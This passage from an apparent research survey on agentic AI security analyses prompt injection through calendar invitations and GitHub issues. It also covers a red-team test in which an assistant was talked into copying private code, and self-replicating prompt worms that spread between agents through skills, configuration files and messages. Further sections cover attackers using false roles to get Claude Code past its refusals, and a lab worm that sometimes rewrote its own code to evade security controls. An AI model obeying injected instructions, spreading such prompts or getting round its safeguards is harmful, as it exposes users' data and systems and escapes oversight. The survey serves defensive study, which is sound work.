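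They describe two similar scenarios with other agents. In one, a customer service worker's agent reads a ticket from a public contact form, collects internal documents from Notion and conversations from Slack, and publishes them in a GitHub issue. In the other, an agent that sorts bug reports posts an attacker's link in a company-wide Slack channel. Nothing leaves the company in the second scenario, at least at first, but the attacker gains a trusted sender for a link that employees may then click.

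Lanyado and colleagues report no fix from Perplexity. They blame the way agents combine a user's separate accounts, which a change to one website would not correct. Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* reports a fix for a different set of Comet flaws. Zenity found that those flaws could let a malicious calendar invitation make the browser's agent steal files and take over the user's password manager. That fix is not evidence that Perplexity also closed the route from GitHub to Gmail.

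### Calendar invitations and Google's assistants

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web and mobile applications and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, including the calendar entry that led Google's assistant to open Zoom. The researchers used only their own accounts and planted the instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The attacks began when the user asked an ordinary question, such as one about upcoming meetings.

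In these assistants, an orchestrator directs separate agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and other services. When the calendar agent returned the title of a poisoned invitation, the title entered the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator could then call a different agent with the user's permissions. This let text in a calendar invitation open the windows and switch on the boiler in an apartment. Other attacks deleted calendar events or extracted the user's emails.

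The Zoom attack reached beyond Google's services because the assistant opened a link that started another application on the user's phone. A similar link opened the phone's browser, where the attacker could work out the user's location. The assistant needed no token for Zoom, so a review of its tokens would have missed this route. The reviewer would also have to check which applications a link can start and what those applications are allowed to do.

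Nassi and colleagues rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, using a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. A threat's impact is its highest score for financial, operational, safety or privacy damage. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, how often the attack is possible, and what the user has to do. For example, an attack that requires the victim's email address and a common question from the victim might score 2 for each of those requirements and 3 for the other four factors. Its likelihood would be (2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 2.67, which counts as "very likely" because it is at least 2.4.

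None of the six scores measures how often the model follows the injected instructions. An attack could therefore count as very likely because it is easy to try, even if it usually fails. The 73 per cent is a share of the threats the researchers chose to analyse, so it does not measure how common such attacks are. The demonstrations are stronger evidence than the ratings because they worked on products the public was using.

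Google learned of the attacks on 22 February 2025 and described its fixes in a statement in June. It had added more confirmation requests before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers for injected prompts. It said all users had these defences before the researchers published. In the statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with the videos of working attacks that the researchers had sent it.

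Confirmation requests and link handling limit what the assistant can do after it reads hostile text, while the classifiers are meant to detect the text itself. None of these measures separates the calendar from the other services in the orchestrator's context. Google validated the defences in its own tests. Nassi and colleagues estimated that mitigations could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

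### Mandiant's test: an outside account on an approved domain

Mandiant's testers tried to extract a company's private code through an internal AI assistant that managed the company's code repositories and its build and release systems. The assistant could connect only to approved domains, including GitHub, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. They then gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled outside the company. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them there.

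In the Drift breach, the attacker took tokens from an agent's connections, whereas here the testers supplied their own token. The assistant read the code with the company's permission and used the testers' token to copy it to an outside account. Revoking the assistant's access would have stopped further copying, but the company could not have revoked the testers' token because it didn't control the outside account.

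The list of approved domains did not stop the transfer because the company's account and the testers' account were both on GitHub. An effective control would have needed to check which account was receiving the code, or refuse tokens that the company had not issued. The description includes no product flaw or fix. GitHub had accepted an upload from someone with a valid token, so the company that ran the assistant would have to change its settings.

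The testers seem to have talked to the assistant directly, whereas the attacks through the GitHub issue and the calendar invitation used indirect injection. If so, a real attacker would first need access to the assistant, perhaps through an employee's account. The test is therefore better evidence of what an intruder with that access could do than of what a stranger could do by email.

### Counting the connections in a small example

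Suppose the clerk's agent can read and write to five services that did not previously exchange data: the mailbox, the contract store, the supplier register, the payment system and the company chat. The agent now connects 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs of services. Data can flow both ways within each pair, so there are 20 one-way routes. A sixth service with the same access would add five pairs and ten routes.

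Some pairs of plugins are much more dangerous than others. Security Boulevard (2025) reports a case from Pynt, a security company, in which one plugin took in emails and another ran code. Together, they let an attacker trigger code execution by sending an email, without the user's approval.

A route needs one service the agent can read and another it can write to. If the agent can read *r* services and write to *w*, and *b* services are in both groups, the number of routes is *r* × *w* − *b*. The agent in the example needs write access only to the mailbox, where it queries suppliers, and the payment system, where it prepares payments, so the company can make the other three tokens read-only. It can also issue tokens that each cover one task and expire when the task ends.

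| Tokens | Services the agent can read | Services it can write to | Pairs joined | One-way routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | All five | All five | 10 | 20 |
| Read-only except where the job requires writing | All five | Mailbox, payment system | 7 | 8 |
| For checking invoices only | Mailbox, contract store, supplier register | Payment system | 3 | 3 |
| For sending payment notices only | Payment system | Mailbox | 1 | 1 |

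Read-only tokens remove 12 of the 20 routes. The agent can no longer alter the supplier register or post a malicious link in the company chat. But as long as it can send email, it can still steal a contract by reading it and emailing it to a stranger.

The token for checking invoices closes that route, because the agent can't send email during the task. A poisoned invoice could still make it prepare a payment to the wrong bank account. No choice of tokens can prevent this, since the agent's job is to turn invoices into payments. The company would need another safeguard, such as having a person compare the account number with the supplier register.

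The figures for single tasks hold only if nothing carries over between tasks. If the agent saves part of a contract to its memory while checking an invoice, it can email that text later with the token for payment notices. An attacker's instructions can also travel through a service, for example from an invoice into the reference field of a payment, where the agent reads them when it prepares the notices. The company would have to clear the agent's memory between tasks and limit what the agent can write in such fields.

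Something other than the model also has to decide which tokens a task requires. If the agent can request them itself, an attacker can use an injected prompt to make it request more. Some jobs are also hard to divide into separate tasks. Lanyado and colleagues recommend giving each agent a single, narrow identity, but concede that this doesn't always help. Their example is a customer service worker whose agent needs access to several systems to answer one ticket.

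## Spread from one agent to another

The clerk's agent may also communicate with other agents. It can hand part of a job to a second agent, post in a channel that colleagues' agents read, or update the supplier register that a purchasing agent consults every morning. An attacker who has compromised the clerk's agent can use any of these routes to get text to an agent that outsiders cannot contact.

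In a single-hop attack, the second agent carries out the attacker's instructions but does not pass them on. The attack is a worm only if the instructions are self-replicating, meaning they also make the second agent pass them on, so they can reach more agents without further work by the attacker. A single hop can still do serious harm if the second agent has the permissions the attacker wants.

### Four channels between agents

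A direct message resembles internal spearphishing because it comes from a known account inside the company. The receiving model can't reliably distinguish a colleague's request from an attacker's.

An agent is more likely to follow instructions that arrive as a delegated task, because its job is to carry out such tasks. A helper agent that questioned every assignment from its orchestrator would be of little use. The surrounding software may also present the task as a message from the user, as in the tests by He and colleagues.

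An attack can spread through shared memory or documents even if the two agents are never active at the same time. The second agent loads a note as part of the company's own records, and the store may not show who wrote the note or what the writer had just read. The similar technique in ATT&CK is tainting shared content. *AEP* (2026) reports that injection succeeded in every case when agents shared all their memory. The protocol it proposes blocked every attack in the same comparison, so full sharing may have been an easy baseline to beat.

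Of the four, agents trust configuration files and skills the most. A configuration file contains instructions for how an agent should behave, and the software often loads it into the system prompt at the start of every session. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with programs, for a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products now use it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the trust in skills to three design choices: agents treat a skill's instructions as if they came from the operator, a single approval by the user gives lasting permission, and the major marketplaces require no security review.

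In February 2026, a campaign compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace to steal credentials, and another campaign in July reached more than 1.7 million installations. These figures do not measure spread between agents, because a poisoned skill can reach thousands of agents through a marketplace without any agent infecting another.

### Two demonstrations from 2024

Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, attacked email assistants. A poisoned email made an assistant copy the attacker's prompt into its own messages, and the assistants that received those messages could do the same. Later papers disagree about how far this went. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II with showing that such prompts can cause worm-like cascades. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the spread as a single hop that ended once the assistant's searches stopped returning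 the poisoned email. They add that the assistants were simplified and that the attacker never gained lasting control of them. They have a reason to emphasize these limits, because they present their own attack as the first worm against a widely used agent platform.

Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, applied the idea to groups of cooperating agents, where malicious prompts copy themselves from one agent to the next. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes the transmission as direct communication between models. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, object that the transmission also depended on the agents' environment. According to their summary, more powerful models carried out the attack more effectively, and tagging messages as coming from another agent was not a sufficient defence by itself.

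Later tests found a different relationship between a model's ability and its susceptibility. They also found ways for the instructions to persist beyond the first session, which Morris II lacked.

### Requests from a fellow agent

Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether a model that refuses a harmful command will run it for another agent. They used 18 models available in July 2025 and counted an attack as successful if the agent ran malware on a test machine. In the first test, the user typed the command. In the second, the agent retrieved a document with the command hidden in it. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to another agent that could run it.

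They tried six prompts on each model, with up to three runs per prompt, and classed a model as vulnerable if at least one run succeeded. The last column of the table, counted from their detailed results, gives the share of the 108 model-prompt pairs that worked.

| Source of the command | Models that ran the malware at least once | Successful pairs of model and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
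| A retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 all ran the command when another agent sent it, but never when it came from a document. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

The results fit that explanation, but the experiment can't rule out two others. The second agent's system prompt stated that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, so it was doing what its prompt described. It also received the bare command. In the other tests, strange spelling and shouted orders surrounded the command, which may have made some models more likely to refuse. A fair comparison would have had a human user send the same bare command to the same agent.

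Lupinacci and colleagues restricted the second agent's tools by giving three of the models a tool that could only check whether a machine was reachable. Harmful commands from the user and the document still got through, but the request from a fellow agent failed because the second agent picked out the machine's address and ignored the rest. The attack worked again on all three models when the tool was built on a program that has an option for running other commands.

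The attack spread only from the first agent to the second. The malware ran on the second agent's machine, and the instructions did not include a step for contacting a third agent.

### AgentHopper and Hades

Rehberger, who demonstrated command and control through ChatGPT's memory, also built a self-replicating attack on coding agents. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes how it spreads:

1. An injected prompt compromises one developer's agent, which downloads and runs the AgentHopper program.
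2. The program finds the code repositories the developer works on, inserts the prompt into them and uploads the changes to GitHub.
3. A second developer downloads the changed code. When that developer's agent reads the prompt, the cycle starts again.

The same prompt worked on GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro because it contained separate instructions for each. In three of the four, the agent first changed its own configuration, for example to allow commands that would normally need approval. The model only had to start the AgentHopper program, which did the copying, so the prompt stayed the same from one developer to the next.

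Rehberger added a switch that required his approval before each infection. He reports no infection rates. The companies had fixed all the flaws before he published, but he thinks the underlying problem remains because coding agents still readily follow malicious instructions, according to *39C3*, heise online's report on his talk at a hacker conference.

*Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026), written for Pillar Security, describes a real worm that used a similar route in June 2026. The worm, Hades, uses a stolen GitHub token to add configuration files for AI coding tools to every repository its victim can change. When another developer opens one of those repositories in Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code, several of the files start a credential-stealing program without asking the developer. Fogel reports that Hades reached 73 Microsoft repositories that month.

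The Hades worm shows that criminals already spread malware through agents' configuration files. But the coding tool's settings make it run the program, so the worm doesn't need a model to follow malicious instructions. Google Cloud describes another malicious file of this kind, a task list for Cursor in a supposed coding challenge, and links it to a known attacker. That file is evidence that attackers target coding tools, but not that they used a worm.

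### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues tested a self-replicating attack on OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent loads its operating rules from a text file at the start of each session. The attack gets the agent to add the attacker's instructions to this file in two places. One addition makes the agent carry out the instructions at the start of every session, and the other makes it pass them on whenever it is active in a shared channel.

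The instructions reached the next agent through a link to a web page, a recommendation to install a poisoned skill, or the full text in a message. Zhang and colleagues combined each of these three routes with three harmful actions and five models, and ran every combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. The infected agent could make up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight conversation turns. A trial counted as a success only if the victim stored the instructions, carried them out after a restart and included them in a later reply.

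| Model | Web page | Skill | Text in a message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most reliable route overall. GLM-5 resisted most attacks through web pages and messages but installed the poisoned skill and followed its instructions in 90 per cent of trials. Repeated attempts also made the worm more successful. Against DeepSeek V3.2, it succeeded on the first attempt in 54 per cent of trials and within three attempts in 78 per cent. None of the five models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the table doesn't show how their agents would have responded.

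A separate test followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The instructions passed from one agent to the next 96 per cent of the time through a skill, 86 per cent through a web page and 74 per cent as text in a message. If each hop were independent, a chain would complete all five hops about 82 per cent of the time with a skill and 22 per cent with text. Skills and web pages deliver an exact copy of the instructions, whereas a model has to write a message out again. Over several hops, the instructions grew vaguer, and an order from a "coordinator" became a suggestion from a peer.

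The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, an independently developed platform, after some adaptation. The success rate of attacks delivered through a skill fell from 91 to 57 per cent, partly because Hermes loads a skill's full text only when a conversation calls for it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* also reports a worm that spread between different agent platforms through stored files. Its analysis suggests that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems. Traditional integrity rules focus on who may write to a file, but an agent that can only read the file can still fall under the control of whoever wrote it.

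### Direct messages between coding agents

AgentWorm's instructions looked like routine setup steps. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could persuade other agents to adopt a belief or goal through conversation alone. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme, and the models they tested include Anthropic's own.

Papadopoulos and colleagues had six agents work on a shared software project. One agent started with a system prompt that gave it a belief and the urge to spread it, and that agent could only send direct messages. To develop such prompts, the researchers had a model rewrite them over several generations and kept those that spread best. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file contained a clear argument for the belief at the end of the run.

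A prompt advocating the dominance of AI over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as concern for whales, spread more widely. Contrary to the finding in Prompt Infection, more capable models tended to be harder to infect, with exceptions. The two results are not directly comparable because Prompt Infection used commands, while here the agents had to adopt a belief. A more capable model may be better both at carrying out instructions it accepts and at recognising those it should refuse.

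In a second arrangement, the infected agent could message only one colleague, who could message the others. The belief then usually failed to spread beyond that colleague. This arrangement is closer to a company's situation, because outsiders can normally reach only the few agents that deal with the public. But the prompts had evolved in an arrangement where every agent could message every other, so a prompt developed to pass through an intermediate agent might spread the belief further.

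An agent can also influence others without sending instructions. In *Thought Virus*, a hidden bias in one agent's prompt spread through a network of six agents, weakening but not disappearing, and could make other agents' answers less truthful. An attacker would have less control over the result than with an explicit command, but a filter that checks for commands would not detect the bias.

### Agents that belong to different companies

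Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different developers exchange tasks. Each agent publishes a description of its abilities, called an agent card. *A2ABreak* (2026) identifies eleven weaknesses that an attacker could exploit even if every developer follows the protocol correctly. The protocol leaves developers to determine who owns a conversation's context, where a delegated task originally came from, whether an agent has the abilities it claims, and how far its credentials extend.

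The missing record of a task's origin matters most for spread. If the clerk's agent passes on a request from a poisoned invoice, the receiving agent may know that the clerk's agent sent it, but not that a stranger wrote it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) notes that earlier studies had found flaws in the A2A protocol's trust model without showing a complete attack, and it assembles one that plants instructions, sends commands and extracts data. The attack uses A2A for command and control, and it doesn't require the instructions to copy themselves.

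An attacker can also wait for other agents to make contact. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) used 106 sample requests to test how GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose an agent to book flights. The models chose the agent with the more positive description about 98 per cent of the time. A malicious agent could therefore attract work with a positive description and then return hostile text with the results.

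The same paper's evidence on spread is weaker. In a group chat among agents running a small Llama 3 model, one agent revealed a secret, but the others did not repeat it. Qiao and colleagues ran each of these tests only three to five times.

### A model with two layers

An agent may face more than one channel at once, and channels that are each too weak to sustain an outbreak alone can sustain one together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), represents this with two layers: a technical layer of links through which a compromise passes automatically, and a persuasive layer of requests that another agent has to accept.

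Suppose a compromised agent has *c* technical links, each of which transmits the compromise with probability *q*. It also sends requests to *c′* agents, each of which accepts with probability *p*. The average number of agents it goes on to compromise, called the effective branching ratio, is:

*R* = *cq* + *c′p*

If *R* is below 1, each round of infections is on average smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, the outbreak can grow.

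If each agent has two technical links with a 30 per cent chance each (*c* = 2, *q* = 0.3) and four requests with a 15 per cent chance each (*c′* = 4, *p* = 0.15), the technical layer gives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the persuasive layer gives 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. Either layer alone would lead to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 compromised agents, including the first. Together they give 1.2, which is enough for the outbreak to grow. Even then, if every agent has exactly two links and four requests, the outbreak dies out by chance about 62 per cent of the time.

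A company that tested only one layer would wrongly conclude that it was safe. In this example, the company could stop the outbreak by cutting off either layer. But if *p* rose to 0.3, the persuasive layer alone would give 1.2, and removing every technical link would no longer stop the outbreak. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about dividing up the technical network.

Adding the two terms is correct only if the layers reach different agents. If the two linked agents are also among the four that receive requests, some attempts reach agents already compromised through the other layer. Each of those two then has a 1 − (0.7 × 0.85) = 0.405 chance of compromise, and the ratio falls to 2 × 0.405 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.11. The formula also assumes that a compromised agent keeps meeting uncompromised ones, which soon stops being true in a small company where the same few agents talk to each other.

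Attempts must also succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful when agents share a model. Suppose *p* = 0.15 because 15 per cent of models always accept the request and the rest never do. A company that runs all its agents on one model then has a persuasive ratio of 4 or 0, rather than the average of 0.6. Nagaraj and Lee regard dependence on a shared model as a risk that adding more agents can't reduce.

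The formula also treats *p* and *q* as constant, but in the AgentWorm tests, repeated attempts raised the success rate and repeated copying lowered it. Nagaraj and Lee also consider the possibility that agents defer to each other more when the system is under stress, which would raise *p* during an outbreak.

Finally, both probabilities must measure whether the receiver becomes a carrier. The 100 per cent in Lupinacci and colleagues' study can't serve as *p*, because their second agent obeyed the command but passed nothing on. Nagaraj and Lee describe their own numbers as illustrative, and the experiments above don't yet provide the values needed to apply the formula to a real company.

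Zhang and colleagues attempt something similar with a single layer. They assume that each infected agent meets five others per cycle and multiply by the success rate measured in tests, which gives a ratio of 2.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 for MiniMax M2.5. The five contacts are a guess, and the ratio for Kimi would fall below 1 if each infected agent met fewer than 2.5 others per cycle.

### Network worms and the limits on spread

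A classic network worm is a program that copies itself exactly from machine to machine, typically through a software flaw that they share. It can infect a machine whether or not anyone is using it, and a patch for the flaw protects the machine. A worm that spreads between agents has to wait until an agent reads the text, and then succeeds only some of the time. AgentHopper moves only when a developer downloads infected code, and Rehberger compares it to the viruses of the floppy disk era, which waited for someone to insert the next disk. (A worm in which an AI agent hacks into each new machine is a different kind of attack, because it doesn't depend on a victim's agent.)

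Machines that run the same software are vulnerable to the same network worm, and agents that run the same model have a similar weakness. But the model may have no single flaw to patch. Companies could fix the holes that AgentHopper used, but the AgentWorm attack relied on ordinary features of OpenClaw. A message that changes slightly with each hop is also harder to recognise by its exact wording, although the changes weaken the message.

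Some warnings help more than others. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune to the beliefs they tested. In the AgentWorm tests, the most specific warning cut the attack's success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent. One likely reason is that the attack's instructions, once stored in an OpenClaw agent's configuration file, had the same standing as the warning. The model often followed whichever gave more concrete steps.

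Limits on what the agent can change are more dependable. OpenClaw has a sandbox setting that confines an agent's tools to a temporary copy of its files, so changes to the configuration file disappear when the session ends. None of the AgentWorm attacks succeeded with this setting on, but it was off in all 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues examined. A ban on most system commands stopped the harmful action every time, but 75 per cent of the agents still stored the instructions and 70 per cent still passed them on, so an agent could infect others without showing symptoms itself.

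Everyday conditions would also slow a worm down. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real channels are full of other messages, that people may notice an odd request to edit a configuration file, and that some platforms shorten or filter long messages. Their test channels had none of these obstacles, so their success rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in practice.

Cleaning up is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can arise between agents in places that no single organisation's controls reach. If the clerk's agent has passed the attacker's instructions to a supplier's agent, the company can remove them from its own files and memory, but the supplier's agent may send them back with the next invoice.

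## Intrusions carried out by AI agents

An attacker's own agent holds no tokens from the victim, so it has to break into each system as a human intruder would. ATT&CK covers those actions, although MITRE wrote the matrix assuming that a person decides what to do next.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only banned accounts with enough detail to map. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the attacker's methods from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 of that version's tactics.

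Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks, most commonly by writing malware (560 accounts, or 67 per cent). Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which made up roughly 97 of the observations (0.7 per cent). Fewer than 12 accounts used it with the remote services through which intruders usually sign in to other machines.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: how threatening the attacker is, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added the parts instead of multiplying them so that a zero in one, such as for malware with no known victim, doesn't make the whole score zero. The score therefore measures how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

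The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and Guru and colleagues call this tactic the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Part of the difference may come from the scoring method, because they list lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight. They found that the ranking barely changed when they removed the attacker's technical skill from the scores, but that check doesn't show how much the weight on lateral movement affected the result.

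The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Use of individual techniques changed much less. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9 per cent and automated exfiltration by 6.2 per cent. Tool development fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary that IT-Online reprinted, describes this as a shift from gaining access to working inside the network. The full report calls the shift "subtle" and adds that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. In both halves of the year, attackers used the models mainly for the early stages of attacks. Neither of the two rising techniques is lateral movement.

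The data also come only from Anthropic, so they leave out attackers it didn't catch, those who used another company's model, and those who ran a model on their own machines. Anthropic can see what an account asked Claude to do, but not necessarily what happened afterwards. If an attacker had Claude write a program that later spread through a network, the account might appear only under malware development. The 6.5 per cent is therefore the share of these accounts that used Claude directly for lateral movement, and attackers who use AI may well move laterally more often than that. Outsiders can't check the classifications against the original records, because Anthropic published only anonymised results.

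### The 2025 espionage campaign

One attacker in the data, a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. MITRE describes the group as probably linked to China. In September 2025, it used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools through MCP servers. They split the attacks into small tasks and gave Claude Code false roles to get past its training to refuse.

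*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code performed 80 to 90 per cent of the operations, with people stepping in at four to six decision points per campaign. At one of those points, according to MITRE's entry, an operator reviewed and approved Claude's summary of the collected data before the data left the network.

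The campaign looks ordinary by ATT&CK's categories. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics, similar to the counts for dozens of medium-risk accounts. They conclude that the group was dangerous because an agent linked the stages, decided in real time where to go next, and acted without waiting for a person, and that ATT&CK has no identifiers for these behaviors. They propose new categories that span the existing tactics, and Anthropic is discussing the idea with MITRE.

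The gap is in what ATT&CK records about each action, since all 13,873 observations fitted an existing category. A technique number identifies what an intruder did, but not who decided to do it or how quickly the next step followed. This was already true of human intruders. MITRE also never offered the number of techniques as a measure of danger.

In MITRE's entry for the campaign, the technique numbers from the current matrix show that the attackers had AI, but not which decisions they left to it. MITRE writes in the notes that Claude Code collected data "without human direction", but the technique it assigns, Automated Collection, would be the same for a simple script. It lists the AI itself as a capability the attackers obtained, alongside network scanners and password crackers.

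The two mappings of this campaign also disagree about lateral movement. MITRE's description names it among the operations that Claude Code performed, but as of August 2026, none of the 26 techniques and sub-techniques in the entry belonged to that tactic. A search of ATT&CK for campaigns with a Lateral Movement technique would therefore not have found this one. Guru and colleagues list two such techniques: signing in to remote machines over SSH and exploiting flaws in remote services. MITRE may have filed some of the same moves under Valid Accounts, where it notes that the attackers used stolen credentials to sign in to internal databases and other systems. The mappings may differ because MITRE worked from public reports, while Anthropic had its own records.

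### The breach in Mexico

The security company Dragos reports in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* that an unidentified attacker used commercial AI to compromise 11 government organisations and a municipal water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. This appears to be the AI-assisted breach in Mexico that MITRE added to ATT&CK in October 2026.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to carry out core parts of the intrusion. The evidence comes from a large collection of materials that another company, Gambit Security, recovered in late February.

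At the water utility, the AI identified a neighbouring network of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. Dragos says the attacker had not prompted it to look for industrial systems. The AI found this new and potentially more dangerous target during the intrusion, whereas the Lockheed Martin chain puts the choice of target first.

ATT&CK's unordered tactics allow for this, but it is less clear whether they describe the attacker's goal or the AI's. The attacker wanted to break into the utility, but the AI first identified the control systems as a possible target, and the attacker could then decide whether to pursue them.

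### What Google has not seen

In contrast to these cases, Google's threat intelligence group said in its report for the third quarter of 2026 that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. CyberInsider takes this to refer only to systems that both discover and exploit unknown software flaws from start to finish.

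Google's own examples come close to autonomy on the broader reading. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials from other organisations in under six hours. The agents managed the search for vulnerable systems and fixed problems without manual help. A China-linked espionage group also tried to use Google's Gemini to design an agent that would examine a target and choose its own actions, but got no further than trying to build it.

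Google and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, because both describe agents that carry out long stretches of an intrusion between human decisions. Neither the credential theft nor the espionage campaign was fully autonomous, since a person wrote the instructions for the first and people made several decisions in the second. Defenders have less time to react while an agent is working between those decisions, whether or not a person approves the last step.

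### A worm that devises its own attacks

Guan and colleagues built a fully autonomous worm in a laboratory. It uses a language model to examine each machine and work out an attack for it, instead of carrying a fixed set of exploits. Anyone can download the model, and the worm is designed to run it on compromised machines with a powerful enough graphics processor. Copies on weaker machines send their queries to the more powerful ones. No AI company could refuse the requests or ban an account, so an attacker with such a worm would not appear in data like Anthropic's.

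The test network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows systems and simulated smart devices. The researchers gave each machine at least one weakness, drawn from CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit, OWASP's list of common web weaknesses, and ATT&CK. The worm follows its own eight phases, which the table pairs with the nearest ATT&CK tactics.

| Phases | What the worm does | Nearest ATT&CK tactic |
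|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Finds machines it can reach and examines one of them | Discovery |
| 3 | Gets a first command to run on that machine | Lateral Movement |
| 4–5 | Looks for a way to gain administrator rights, then uses it | Discovery, Privilege Escalation |
| 6–8 | Copies itself to the machine and starts the copy | Lateral Movement, Execution |

Lateral movement has its classic meaning here, since the worm enters and controls a remote machine without permission. Unlike prompts that replicate between agents, the worm can attack a machine that has no AI on it.

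The worm also has to complete the stages in order. Software around the model checks that it has met the goal of each phase before letting it start the next, but skips privilege escalation if the worm already has administrator rights. Guan and colleagues added this structure because small models tended to lose track, for example by trying to gain higher permissions on a machine they had not yet entered. They cite similar experience with Incalmo, another research system, which succeeded in 37 of 40 test networks after its designers rebuilt it around the cyber kill chain, a model that Lockheed Martin's analysts devised for defenders.

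Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, it found the weakness in 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained administrator rights on 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. They describe the 23.1 machines as 73.8 per cent of the network, but the correct share is 70 per cent. The higher percentage is the share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had found. The longest line of descent had seven generations.

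Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, it had chosen a suitable method but written faulty code. The worm still spread because other copies tried the same machine again with a different approach, but this made it slow, and it took about five days to reach half the network.

It could also use flaws that became public after the model's training ended. On three machines with such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, using public advisories that the researchers' software supplied during the attempts. Patching a fixed list of old flaws would therefore not have been enough to stop it.

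The network was much easier to attack than a company's would be. Every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other, and none had antivirus or monitoring software. In the main runs, a shared pool of processors ran the model for all copies of the worm, so it didn't have to supply its own computing power. In a separate test on machines with their own processors, it set up both the model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. The study is good evidence that an agent can carry out the whole sequence unaided, but it doesn't show how far one would get against active defenders.

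The worm was doing what its designers had asked. Nobody had told it to change its own code, but it sometimes did so to get around a machine's security controls. The researchers expected attacks inside the test network and had placed their main safeguards where the worm could not alter them.

### The Hugging Face incident

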